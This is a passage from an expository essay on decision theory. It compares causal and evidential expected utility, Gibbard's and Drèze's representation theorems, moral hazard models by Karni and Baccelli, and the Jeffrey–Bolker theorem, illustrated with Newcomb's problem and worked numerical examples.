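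Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains how these conditionals are related to Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Suppose there is always a fact about which outcome each option would lead to. A dependency hypothesis K can then be a list of such facts, one for each option, which makes it one of the functions from options to outcomes, read causally. The probability of "if I did A, the outcome would be O" is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses on which A would lead to O. So, assuming that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, the two formulas give the same result:

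Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

where the first sum is over outcomes and the second over hypotheses.

Lewis denied that there is always a fact about how an act you don't take would have turned out. Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you don't take it, perhaps there is no fact about whether you would have lost $99 or $100. The conditionals "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" would then both have probability zero and add nothing to the sum, so this terrible bet would have an expected utility of zero. Lewis's solution was to let dependency hypotheses specify chances. If you took the bet, you would have a 50% chance of each loss, so its expected value is −$99.50.

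Brian Skyrms reached much the same theory by another route. He wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals, which he considered ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates the factors that the agent's act may influence from those it may not. Each Kᵢ in his partition is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each Cⱼ in a second partition specifies some of the factors the agent may influence. His formula, the K-expectation of an act A, is

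Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · u(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

Decision theorists call both the set of Kᵢ and the set of Lewis's dependency hypotheses a K-partition. If the student is certain that studying raises their chance of passing from 30% to 80%, a single K has probability 1, and the inner sum gives 13.4 and 3.9, as before.

Like EDT, the inner sum uses conditional probabilities, but only within a single K. In Fisher's smoking case, the smoker has the gene in one K and lacks it in another. Once we hold the gene fixed, smoking is no longer evidence about cancer, so the correlation does not lower the inner sum for smoking. Gallow shows that Skyrms's and Lewis's calculations agree under fairly mild assumptions, even if one partition is finer than the other.

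### Causally independent and still correlated

An agent's choice cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Any such influence would be another way outcomes depend on the choice, and a complete hypothesis would already include it. The choice can still be evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose that someone facing Newcomb's problem thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time about each kind of chooser, we have

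- P(full | one box) = 0.9
- P(full | both boxes) = 0.1
- P(full) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

EDT uses the first two figures and favours one-boxing, as before. CDT uses the third for both options and favours two-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $501,000, compared with $500,000 for one-boxing. Under the new description, the act no longer affects the states but is still correlated with them.

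Savage's formula uses the same P for every act. When the states are dependency hypotheses, it becomes Σ P(K) · u(A & K), which is Lewis's formula for causal expected utility. So anyone who accepts the axioms on these states, and accepts that P gives their actual degrees of belief in them, is committed to CDT. Skyrms (1990), writing from the causal side, notes that Savage's theory gives the right answers in cases like Newcomb's if we choose states that the acts do not causally influence.

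### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard made this connection precise in a 1984 conference paper, published as *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility* (1986). "Instrumental expected utility" is his name for the quantity in Stalnaker's formula. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) restates the result, which requires that the agent obey Savage's axioms and that their beliefs meet two further conditions for every option A and state S.

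**Definiteness of Outcome.** Let X be any proposition the agent cares about, in the sense of not being indifferent between X and its negation. Then either

P((A □→ X) & S) = P(S) or P((A □→ ¬X) & S) = P(S)

In other words, given S, the agent is certain whether X would be true if they did A.

**Instrumental Act Independence.** The agent is certain that S would hold if they did A if and only if S actually holds:

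P((A □→ S) ↔ S) = 1

Under these conditions, the expected utility that Savage's theorem assigns to each option equals its causal expected utility. Instrumental Act Independence makes P(A □→ S) equal to P(S), so Stalnaker's Σ P(A □→ S) · u(A & S) equals Savage's Σ P(S) · u(A & S). Definiteness of Outcome ensures that an option and a state together determine everything the agent cares about, so u(A & S) is the utility of one definite outcome.

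On the causal reading, "full" and "empty" pass both tests, but "right" and "wrong" fail Instrumental Act Independence. Suppose the predictor has correctly forecast that I will take one box. "Right" is then true, but "if I took both boxes, the predictor would be right" is false. On the backtracking reading, "right" and "wrong" pass, while "full" and "empty" fail. The proof works on either reading, so the theorem supports CDT only if □→ is read causally.

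Instrumental Act Independence also does not imply evidential independence, which requires that P(S | A) = P(S). In the example above, the agent is certain that the box is full if and only if it would be full if they took one box. Learning that they will take one box does not change this certainty, but it raises their probability for both sides of the equivalence from 0.5 to 0.9. The conditionals are therefore correlated with the choice.

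Definiteness of Outcome also limits where the theorem applies, because it rules out the chancy dependency hypotheses that Lewis introduced for coins. If the student cares about passing, but there is no fact about whether they would pass if they studied, then no state can satisfy the condition.

### Joyce's assessment

Joyce points out that Gibbard's result no longer characterizes expected utility maximization by constraints on preference alone, because both added conditions concern what the agent believes. Some theorists will consider this a defect. Armendt, for example, tries to identify the right states from conditional preferences. Joyce considers constraints on belief appropriate and thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. In his view, that reduction leads to an unacceptable pragmatism about belief and forces theorists to impose overly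 strong structural requirements on preference.

This seems right for Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box because they think their choice affects the contents may rank the two options the same way as someone who thinks it is only a sign of the contents. Gibbard's conditions distinguish these two people.

Joyce objects to using Savage's theorem at all, because CDT then inherits its problems, particularly constant acts and the inability to handle small worlds. Gibbard's conditions make the small-world problem harder to avoid. An agent who cares about what the money will buy, or how a friend will react to their choice, needs states that settle these matters too, so the simple table with "full" and "empty" is not enough. Joyce accepts that Gibbard's result gives CDT a foundation when the two conditions hold, but he thinks a different theorem would serve better.

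### The evidentialist's reply

An evidentialist can accept Gibbard's theorem and still take one box. They can say that Instrumental Act Independence is simply a premise, and that nothing in Savage's axioms makes causal independence the relevant kind. They can also replace it with their own condition, that P(S | A) = P(S) for every option and state. The formulas then coincide in a different way:

Σ P(S) · u(A & S) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S) = V(A)

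When the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, as in the table with "right" and "wrong", Savage's expected utility equals evidential expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines evidential and causal decision theory with the same formula, so that they differ only in the kind of independence they require between states and acts. Supporters of each theory think the other side is making the same kind of mistake as the student who decides not to study.

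The evidentialist can add that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas the notion of causal influence is contested. The textbook counts this as an advantage of EDT, and cites Bertrand Russell's wish to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. The point is fair but not decisive, because we need some idea of what acts bring about to describe Newcomb's problem. Part of the description is that the choice does not change what is in the boxes.

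The case for causal independence has to come from outside the theorem. In one of the textbook's arguments, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. You already know what her advice will be, so it seems you should follow it even if she doesn't exist. An evidentialist will answer that the friend's advice takes the contents as given, while you have to choose without knowing them, and for you the choice is evidence about the contents.

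This answer implies that an agent should sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor, who is right 95% of the time in the textbook's version, threatens to reveal the box's contents unless you pay £100,000. An evidentialist who saw the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, and she expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so she expects about £51,000 if she doesn't pay. If she pays and takes one box, she expects about £850,000 after the payment, so EDT recommends paying. To most causal decision theorists, it seems irrational to refuse free information about a box whose contents are already fixed. Evidentialists can reply that people who pay will usually end up much richer than people who don't.

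## Letting the probabilities of states depend on the act

Economists usually leave the states as they are and let their probabilities vary with what the agent does. Their standard case is moral hazard, in which someone can change the odds of an event that their own payoff depends on. A homeowner whose fire insurance pays more than the house is worth may become careless or even burn the house down. The probability of "fire" then depends on how the homeowner behaves, which depends on the policy.

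### Drèze's archer

Jacques Drèze developed an axiomatic theory of such cases in his 1958 doctoral thesis and a 1961 paper. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (Drèze 1987) introduces the theory with the example of an archer at the Olympics. The archer is indifferent between betting $100 on winning, on losing, and on a coin landing heads. With $100,000 at stake, they might prefer to bet on losing, since they could miss on purpose.

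The agent openly chooses a "game", which assigns to each state a prize or a lottery over prizes. The agent also chooses a "strategy", such as aiming badly, which nobody else observes and which does not appear in the formal theory. The agent has preferences over lotteries whose prizes are games. Such a lottery is drawn at once, so the agent knows which game they are playing before the state is settled. Any lottery inside a game is drawn after the state is known.

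These preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of ordering, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. The rest of the theory modifies Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 version of Savage's theorem. Under their "reversal of order" axiom, the agent does not care whether a random draw comes before or after the state is known. Drèze requires only that the agent never strictly prefers the later draw.

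Suppose the archer wins half the time when trying and can always lose on purpose. A fair coin toss decides whether the prize, which has utility 1, is awarded for winning or for losing. If the toss comes before the contest, the archer can try for whichever result earns the prize. Their chance of getting it is then 0.5 if it is for winning and 1 if it is for losing, or 0.75 on average. If the toss comes after the contest, their chance is 0.5 whatever they do. So a preference for the early toss is a sign that the archer expects to influence the result.

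Three more axioms complete the theory. The agent's preferences between prizes do not reverse from one state to another, and the agent is not indifferent between all games. Finally, timing does not matter in a lottery between any game and a constant game, which has the same prize in every state and so gives the agent no reason to influence anything. Drèze proves that there is then a utility function u and a set 𝒫 of probability functions such that the value of a game g is

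V(g) = max Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)), with the maximum taken over all p in 𝒫

The agent behaves as if choosing, for each game, the strategy that gives that game the highest expected utility. The set 𝒫 is unique if we require it to be closed and to contain every mixture of its members. In the archer's case, two bets are enough to find it. A bet with a prize of utility 1 is worth 0.5 if it is on winning and 1 if it is on losing, so the archer's probability of winning can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The two values add up to 1.5, whereas they would add up to 1 for someone with a single probability function.

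Drèze excludes agents who care about the strategy itself, for example because effort is unpleasant. He also excludes a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the stakes rise.

### The manager's bets

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, applies the same maximizing rule to Savage's own acts, without Drèze's lotteries. In his example, a manager is offered bets on whether an employee gets a promotion, which she herself decides. If a bet pays $100 for no promotion, she will refuse the promotion, so she doesn't care whether promotion would have paid $50 or nothing. But if no promotion pays only $50, she does care whether promotion pays $100 or nothing. Promotion is therefore not a null event for her, and her indifference in the first case violates P3. She will typically violate P2 as well, like the bettor whose jockeys respond to the bets.

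She still satisfies P4, because she ranks events by the highest probability she can give them, and this ranking is the same for every pair of prizes. But she can violate P4 if using her influence lowers her utility. Suppose granting the promotion lowers it by 20 units and each dollar is worth one unit. If the bets pay $100 or nothing, she prefers betting on the promotion (100 − 20 = 80) to betting on a fair coin (50). If they pay $50 or $40, she prefers the coin, which is worth 45, because if she bet on the promotion, she would refuse to grant it and collect $40.

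None of this behaviour proves that the manager has any influence, because an optimist with none could make exactly the same bets. In a well-known model of choice under uncertainty, an agent with several probability functions evaluates each bet by the least favourable one. An optimist would use the most favourable one instead, which is also the manager's rule when influence is free.

Joyce holds that Savage's framework makes sense only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the agent's choice. Baccelli replies that the framework can still describe the behaviour of someone whose choices affect those probabilities. I think both can be right, because Joyce is concerned with what an agent ought to choose, and a good description of the manager's bets need not be good advice.

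### When utility depends on the state

An observer who is wrong about someone's utilities can also misjudge their beliefs, as in the earlier example of bets on illness. This problem arises even for agents with no influence, and Drèze and the economist Edi Karni also hoped that moral hazard would solve it. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) gives a similar example from Aumann's 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He would still rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, because the money would be worth little to him without her. An observer who overlooks this will conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than die.

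The problem is very general. Expected utility depends on the probability of a state only through its product with utility, and, as Baccelli notes, for any other probability function q that gives every state some probability,

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

So q predicts the same choices as p if we multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). We could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who obeys Savage's axioms and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities. We can't even be sure which states an agent considers possible, since a state with probability zero looks the same as one in which the agent does not care what happens.

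This can matter in practice. In an example from Karni (2007), *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, a boat owner designs a contract to make a skipper train hard for a three-boat race. The owner assumes that the skipper shares the owner's odds and does not care about winning for its own sake. Both assumptions are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the contract works. Then one rival withdraws, and everybody updates their odds. The errors may no longer cancel out, so a new contract designed in the same way can lead the skipper to train lightly.

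An agent's influence over the states might help an observer identify their probabilities, because it provides more evidence. According to Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, the set of probabilities is uniquely identified when it is "full-dimensional", which requires as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. They later equated this with the agent's being able to influence every state, but Baccelli has a counterexample. Suppose an agent can give s₁ and s₃ any equal probability p, leaving 1 − 2p for s₂. The agent can then influence all three states, but would make the same choices if the probabilities were p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2 and the utilities in s₁, s₂ and s₃ were multiplied by 2, 1 and 2/3. An observer therefore can't tell from the choices whether s₁ and s₃ are always equally likely or s₃ is always three times as likely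 as s₁.

### Karni's observable actions

Karni assumes that we can observe the agent's actions. In a theorem published in 2006 and restated in the 2007 paper, preferences are over pairs (a, b) of an action and a bet. The action might be an exercise regimen and the bet a health insurance policy. Bets pay money depending on which "effect" occurs, such as illness or health. Effects determine payoffs as Savage's states do, but the agent may influence which effect occurs.

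The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. In place of Savage's remaining axioms, Karni requires that how strongly the agent prefers one sum of money to another, given an effect, does not depend on the action that led to it. He also assumes that there are enough bets under which the agent is indifferent between all actions, because the costs of the actions exactly offset their benefits. For a given action a, the agent then ranks bets by

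Σ π(θ; a) · u(b(θ), θ)

where π(θ; a) is the probability of effect θ given a, and the utility of money may depend on the effect. An increasing function for each action converts these sums to a common scale. Karni concedes that the probabilities are unique only given an arbitrary choice of utility scale, which is the same weakness he finds in Savage.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, a preprint of an article published in 2011, removes this weakness by adding signals. Preferences are now over plans, which specify an action and a bet for each signal the agent may receive before acting, and for receiving none. P2's counterpart is "coordinate independence". If two plans prescribe the same thing after some signal, then changing what both prescribe after it, in the same way, does not change which plan is better. Other axioms require, for example, that the agent's beliefs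 without a signal match the average of their beliefs after each signal. The value of a plan is

Σₓ μ(x) · [Σ π(θ | x, a) · u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)]

where μ(x) is the probability of signal x, a and b are what the plan prescribes after x, and v(a) is the direct cost or benefit of the action.

To see how this identifies beliefs, suppose that being ill is as bad for someone as losing $40,000. A policy that pays them $40,000 if they fall ill leaves them equally well off in sickness and in health. Exercise still takes effort, but they no longer benefit from lowering their risk of illness, so a worrying cholesterol test gives them no new reason to exercise. Under other policies, the test can affect whether they exercise. An observer can therefore look for policies under which signals do not affect how the agent compares actions, and infer that each of these policies gives the agent the same utility whatever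 happens.

We can combine two such policies, with utilities 1 and 0, into a bet that pays what the better one pays if the person is ill and what the worse one pays if they are healthy. If someone who exercises finds this bet exactly as good as a third such policy with utility 0.2, their probability of illness given exercise is 0.2. The method requires the probabilities to depend on the action, because otherwise every policy would pass the test.

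Baccelli objects that this gives us only how likely the agent thinks illness is if they exercise and if they don't, whereas someone who wants to use the agent's opinion in their own decisions may need a probability that does not depend on the agent's actions.

### Obeying Savage without independence

As in the horse race, probabilities that vary with the act generally lead to violations of Savage's axioms if utility does not vary too. But effort usually has a cost, so there is good reason to let utility depend on the act as well. Baccelli shows that the two kinds of dependence can then cancel out. Consider two acts with monetary outcomes:

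| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Suppose an agent obeys Savage's axioms, with probabilities p = (1/5, 3/5, 1/5) and utility u(x) = x. The certainty equivalent of an act is the sum of money that the agent finds exactly as good as the act. With these numbers it is just the expected payoff:

- f: 49/5 + 75/5 + 1/5 = 25
- g: 2/5 + 6/5 + 32/5 = 8

Now give f the probabilities (12/35, 17/35, 6/35) and the utility function √x, and give g the probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the utility function log₂ x:

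- f: (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, and the sum of money whose square root is 5 is 25
- g: 0 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, and the sum of money whose base-2 logarithm is 3 is 8

The certainty equivalents are the same as before. If we multiply the square roots by 5 and the logarithms by 8/3, the expected utilities also become 25 and 8. All other acts can keep the original p and u, so the agent's whole ranking is unchanged and still satisfies every axiom.

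On the moral hazard reading, this agent works to make the better outcomes more likely. Choosing f raises the probability of the state in which f pays 49 from 0.2 to about 0.34, and choosing g raises the probability of the state in which g pays 32 from 0.2 to 0.5. The disutility of the effort exactly offsets the gain. Such an exact offset would be a remarkable coincidence for a real person, and Baccelli calls such cases exceptional.

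No coincidence is needed if utility may also depend on the state. We can then use a different q for each act in the equation above, and redescribe anyone who obeys Savage's axioms as having probabilities that vary with the act. So obeying the axioms does not show that an agent believes the states are independent of what they do.

### Influence and evidence

In moral hazard, the act influences the state, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is only evidence about the state. In both cases the probability of the state conditional on the act varies with the act, which raises the question of whether these axiom systems can distinguish the two cases.

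Drèze's theorem cannot distinguish an agent who treats the act as evidence about the state from one who thinks the act causes it. In the earlier two-button version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor filled the box if it predicted that you would press the left button. Somebody else will now get the contents, and you can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the box is full or one that pays $100 if it is empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever ticket you hold. A follower of EDT who values money linearly will pay up to $90 for either ticket, planning to press left with the "full" ticket and right with the "empty" one. Someone who thinks that the buttons fill and empty the box with 90% reliability will pay the same. Drèze's theorem assigns both of them probabilities of "full" ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. A follower of CDT who thinks the buttons do nothing has a single probability for "full",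 so the two tickets together are worth $100 to them.

Making the actions observable does not by itself distinguish an agent who follows EDT from one who believes the buttons work. In Karni's 2006 theory, the probability of "full" is 0.9 given the left button and 0.1 given the right one for both agents, and they rank all pairs of buttons and tickets in the same way. The theorem recovers the weights an agent uses, but not the agent's reason for using them.

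Karni's theory with signals can sometimes separate the two. Suppose a friend may look into the box and tell you what is in it before you press a button. In Karni's formula, each signal has the same probability whatever action the agent takes. If the buttons do nothing and your friend tells you the box is full, "full" has probability 1 for both buttons. Averaging over what the friend might say then gives "full" the same probability for both buttons when you hear nothing, which rules out the evidentialist's 0.9 and 0.1. The formula allows those probabilities if the buttons affect what is in the box, because what the friend sees beforehand then doesn't settle what will be there afterwards.

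An evidentialist facing such signals will generally violate coordinate independence, because what a plan prescribes after "full" can be evidence about how likely the friend is to say "full". Karni justifies fixed signal probabilities on the grounds that signals arrive before the agent acts. He concludes that any remaining dependence on the action must reflect the agent's beliefs about their own influence. An evidentialist will reject this inference, because they treat their choice as evidence about the predictor's forecast even though the forecast came first. If none of the available signals carries information about the box, the evidentialist fits Karni's formula again, but on his interpretation they would count as believing that the buttons work.

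## The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, which needs no independence

Richard Jeffrey's theory treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and the agent has a single preference ranking over them. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for such rankings in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). His *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) explains the theorem's use in decision theory. The theorem does not require acts to be independent of anything, so it applies to Newcomb's problem without modification.

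### Propositions as news

A proposition in this theory is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "I take one box", "the opaque box is full" and "I take one box and the opaque box is full" all belong to the same Boolean algebra, a collection that also contains every proposition we can build from its members with "not", "and" and "or". According to Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, an agent prefers X to Y if, all things considered, they would rather learn that X is true than that Y is true. The agent can therefore rank "the opaque box is full" against "I take both boxes", even though they can choose only the second.

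Bolker requires the algebra to be complete, so it must contain the disjunction of any collection of its members, however large. He also requires it to be atomless, so that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) illustrates atomlessness with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. Savage treated the swim as an outcome with its own utility. But I might get cramp while swimming and drown, so how much I want the swim depends on how likely I think these things are. In an atomless algebra, how much I want any proposition to be true depends in the same way on how likely I think the more specific possibilities within it are.

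Options can be divided too. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They first see "divide the orange" as a single compromise, then notice that it covers several possibilities, including one in which the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. The number of options can still be finite, because people can draw finer distinctions than they can control.

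Jeffrey's formula for desirability says that if X and Y cannot both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)·V(X) + P(Y)·V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

So the desirability of a disjunction is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is given that the disjunction is true. Take again the person who thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

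| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| One box, and full | 0.45 | 1,000,000 |
| One box, and empty | 0.05 | 0 |
| Both boxes, and full | 0.05 | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes, and empty | 0.45 | 1,000 |

"I take one box" is the disjunction of the first two rows, so its desirability is (0.45 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0)/0.5 = 900,000. "I take both boxes" has a desirability of 101,000, and both figures match the evidential calculation. The same formula gives "the box is full" a desirability of 1,000,100 and "the predictor is right" a desirability of 500,500.

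### The axioms

The first axiom is that preference is complete and transitive over all propositions except the contradiction. There are three others.

**Averaging.** If X and Y are incompatible, then "X or Y" ranks strictly between them when the agent prefers one to the other, and level with both when the agent is indifferent. For example, someone who would rather hear that they are going to Paris than to Leeds should find "Paris or Leeds" worse news than Paris and better news than Leeds.

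Averaging is much weaker than Savage's P2. It requires "I take one box" to rank between getting $1,000,000 and getting nothing, and "I take both boxes" to rank between getting $1,001,000 and getting $1,000. These ranges overlap, so either option can rank higher.

The argument against one-boxing on the full/empty table used the imaginary act Hybrid, which pays $1,001,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. The proposition closest to Hybrid is "both boxes and full, or one box and empty", which is true exactly when the predictor is wrong. The agent already has a probability for this proposition and doesn't have to imagine a new act.

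**Impartiality.** Suppose my train might be cancelled because of snow or because of a strike, but not both, and I would mind either equally. Compare "snow or a free upgrade" with "strike or a free upgrade", where the upgrade is only possible if the train runs. If snow is more likely than a strike, the first is worse news, because it makes a cancellation more likely. So if the two are equally good news, snow and a strike must be equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use in place of the upgrade. Formally, write ~ for indifference, and let A, B and C be pairwise incompatible, with A ~ B but not A ~ C. If "A or C" ~ "B or C", then "A or D" ~ "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.

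**Continuity.** The propositions "the letter arrives within n days", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, form a sequence in which each implies the next. Their disjunction is "the letter arrives eventually". If that ranks strictly between two other propositions, "the letter arrives within n days" must also rank between them once n is large enough. The same must hold for every such sequence, and also for sequences that become more specific, provided their limit is not the contradiction.

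Impartiality is the hardest of these to justify. Broome points out that the obvious explanation, just given, assumes that desirabilities are probability-weighted averages, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, think that impartiality has no justification apart from its role in the proof. They also object to a side effect of averaging. If Y had probability zero, "X or Y" would have the same desirability as X, which violates averaging when the agent prefers X to Y. Every proposition in the ranking must therefore have positive probability. Bolker replied that we can leave out propositions the agent gives probability zero. But this is awkward in game theory, where players often need to consider moves they are sure nobody will make,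 and it would prevent someone who is certain of taking both boxes from ranking one-boxing at all.

### How the proof recovers probabilities

In a later paper for philosophers, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker describes the main idea of his proof. Suppose first that we already have P and V. For any number x, define

J(x, A) = x·P(A) − P(A)·V(A) = P(A)·(x − V(A))

This is zero if A has desirability x, positive if A is worse, and negative if A is better. For a fixed x it is also additive, so if A and B are incompatible, J(x, A or B) = J(x, A) + J(x, B).

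We can think of x as the pivot of a seesaw. In the Newcomb example, let x be 500,500. "One box, and full" is better than x by 499,500, and "both boxes, and empty" is worse than x by the same amount. Each has probability 0.45, so the two balance, and their disjunction, "the predictor is right", has a desirability of 500,500.

The proof runs this in reverse, starting from a preference ranking, which determines which propositions balance at each level. Bolker shows that, given continuity, any ranking that satisfies averaging comes from some family of additive functions like J, one for each level. These functions might be largely unrelated, in which case no single probability function would underlie them all. Impartiality holds if and only if they can all be written as weighted sums of the same two functions. One of the two can serve as P and the other as the product of P and V, so dividing the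 second by the first gives V.

### The same answer on every table

Take any partition E₁, E₂, and so on. Jeffrey's formula implies that

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ | A) · V(A & Eᵢ)

leaving out any Eᵢ that is incompatible with A. This property is called partition invariance. In Newcomb's problem, moving from the full/empty table to the right/wrong table only changes the order in which we add the two terms for two-boxing. Both tables therefore give 900,000 and 101,000, whereas the verdict of Savage's formula depended on the table.

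The states don't even have to determine the agent's payoff. Suppose a friend has looked inside the opaque box. She always smiles if it is full and smiles half the time if it is empty, whatever you are going to do. If you take one box, the probability that she smiles is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The expected payoff given one-boxing and a smile is 900,000/0.95, or about 947,368, and the expected payoff given one-boxing and no smile is zero. The total is again 0.95 × 947,368 + 0.05 × 0 = 900,000.

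Joyce thinks any reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant, because the decisions people face are small worlds. Partition invariance is an advantage of Jeffrey's theory over Savage's, but it isn't an argument for one-boxing, since Joyce also gives a partition-invariant version of CDT.

### One ranking, many probabilities

In Savage's theorem the probability function is unique, given his assumption that utility does not depend on the state. In Bolker's it usually isn't. If P and V represent a ranking, then so do

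P′ = P·(cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the propositions in the same order
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the tautology, which keeps the total probability at 1
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, which keeps all the probabilities positive

No other pairs represent the same ranking. In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz credits both Kurt Gödel and Bolker with showing that the probabilities are not unique.

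Suppose a job applicant thinks that an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. The tautology then has a desirability of 0. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 meets all three conditions:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Offer, or rejection on a weekday | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Offer or rejection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
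| Rejection | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

(The second row assumes that half of rejections come on weekdays and that the applicant doesn't care when they hear.) With the new numbers, the applicant thinks an offer is three times as likely as a rejection, but a rejection is now three times as far below zero as an offer is above it. The ranking is the same, and it would be for any other propositions we could build by dividing up offer and rejection, because P′V′ equals PV in every row. As Schwarz says, the ranking determines at most the product of probability and desirability, not how much each contributes.

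With a = d = 1 and b = 0, c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, and the probability of an offer becomes (1 + c)/2. So this ranking is compatible with any probability of an offer strictly between 0 and 1. However, Broome notes that a proposition ranked equally with the tautology keeps its probability. The ratio of the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions is also fixed, because the transformation multiplies both by the same factor.

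The ranking may not even show whether the agent thinks that acts and states are correlated. Consider someone deciding whether to bet on heads. Winning has a desirability of 1, losing −1 and not betting 0. They think they are as likely to bet as not, and that the coin is fair and independent of their choice, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The same transformation gives:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
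|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Bet, tails | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| No bet, heads | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| No bet, tails | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under P′, the probability of heads is 3/4 if they bet and 1/2 if they don't. So a person who thinks their choice has nothing to do with the coin can rank all of these propositions exactly the same way as a person who thinks betting is a sign of heads.

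### What restores uniqueness

One solution is to assume that desirability is unbounded both above and below. Then cV + d can be positive everywhere only if c is zero, so d = 1, P′ is the same as P, and V′ is aV + b. This is the same kind of uniqueness as in Savage's theorem.

Joyce thinks rational agents should never have unbounded preferences, because of the St. Petersburg paradox. A gamble that yields 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, has infinite expected utility. Broome replies in effect that this is no problem for Jeffrey's theory, because the gamble is constructed by attaching chosen probabilities to outcomes, which the theory does not allow. But he also finds it hard to say what unbounded preferences would be like. Jeffrey stated a condition on preferences equivalent to unboundedness, but Broome finds it hard to grasp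 intuitively, so it is difficult to judge whether anyone satisfies it.

The other solution is to ask the agent directly which propositions they think are more likely. The applicant's judgment that an offer and a rejection are equally likely is alone enough to rule out every value of c except zero. Joyce's general result adds a "confidence ranking" to the preference ranking. The confidence ranking must obey Bruno de Finetti's axioms for comparative probability and a continuity condition, and it must fit the agent's preferences. For example, suppose X is at least as good as Y and Z is better than both, but "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z". X lowers the value of the disjunction more than Y does, even though X is no worse than Y, so the agent must be at least as confident of X as of Y. Under these conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

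Joyce considers this more than a technical fix. He shows that people with bounded preferences can satisfy Bolker's axioms while holding beliefs that no probability function fits, such as being more confident of X than of Y and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y. He rejects the view that rational people have no opinions about likelihood beyond those their preferences reveal, because he thinks how strongly someone wants things can't limit what they are able to believe. For example, a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely.

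Mongin and Baccelli object that adding a confidence ranking abandons the main tradition of decision theory, which derives subjective probability from preference alone. They are right, but Savage's method of deriving a unique probability also has a drawback. It requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform, such as Broome's example of a gamble that makes tomorrow's weather depend on how a coin lands. Jeffrey's theory never requires an agent to rank such acts, and he regarded this as its main virtue. Bolker and Jeffrey explain that their theory leaves probabilities less precisely determined because it uses fewer preferences as data.

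### Good news and good choices

Bolker's theorem still holds when acts and states are correlated. But the theorem represents a ranking of news, and we need a further argument to show that people should choose the option that would be the best news. A two-boxer can accept every axiom and agree that learning they were about to take only one box would be very good news, but still take both.

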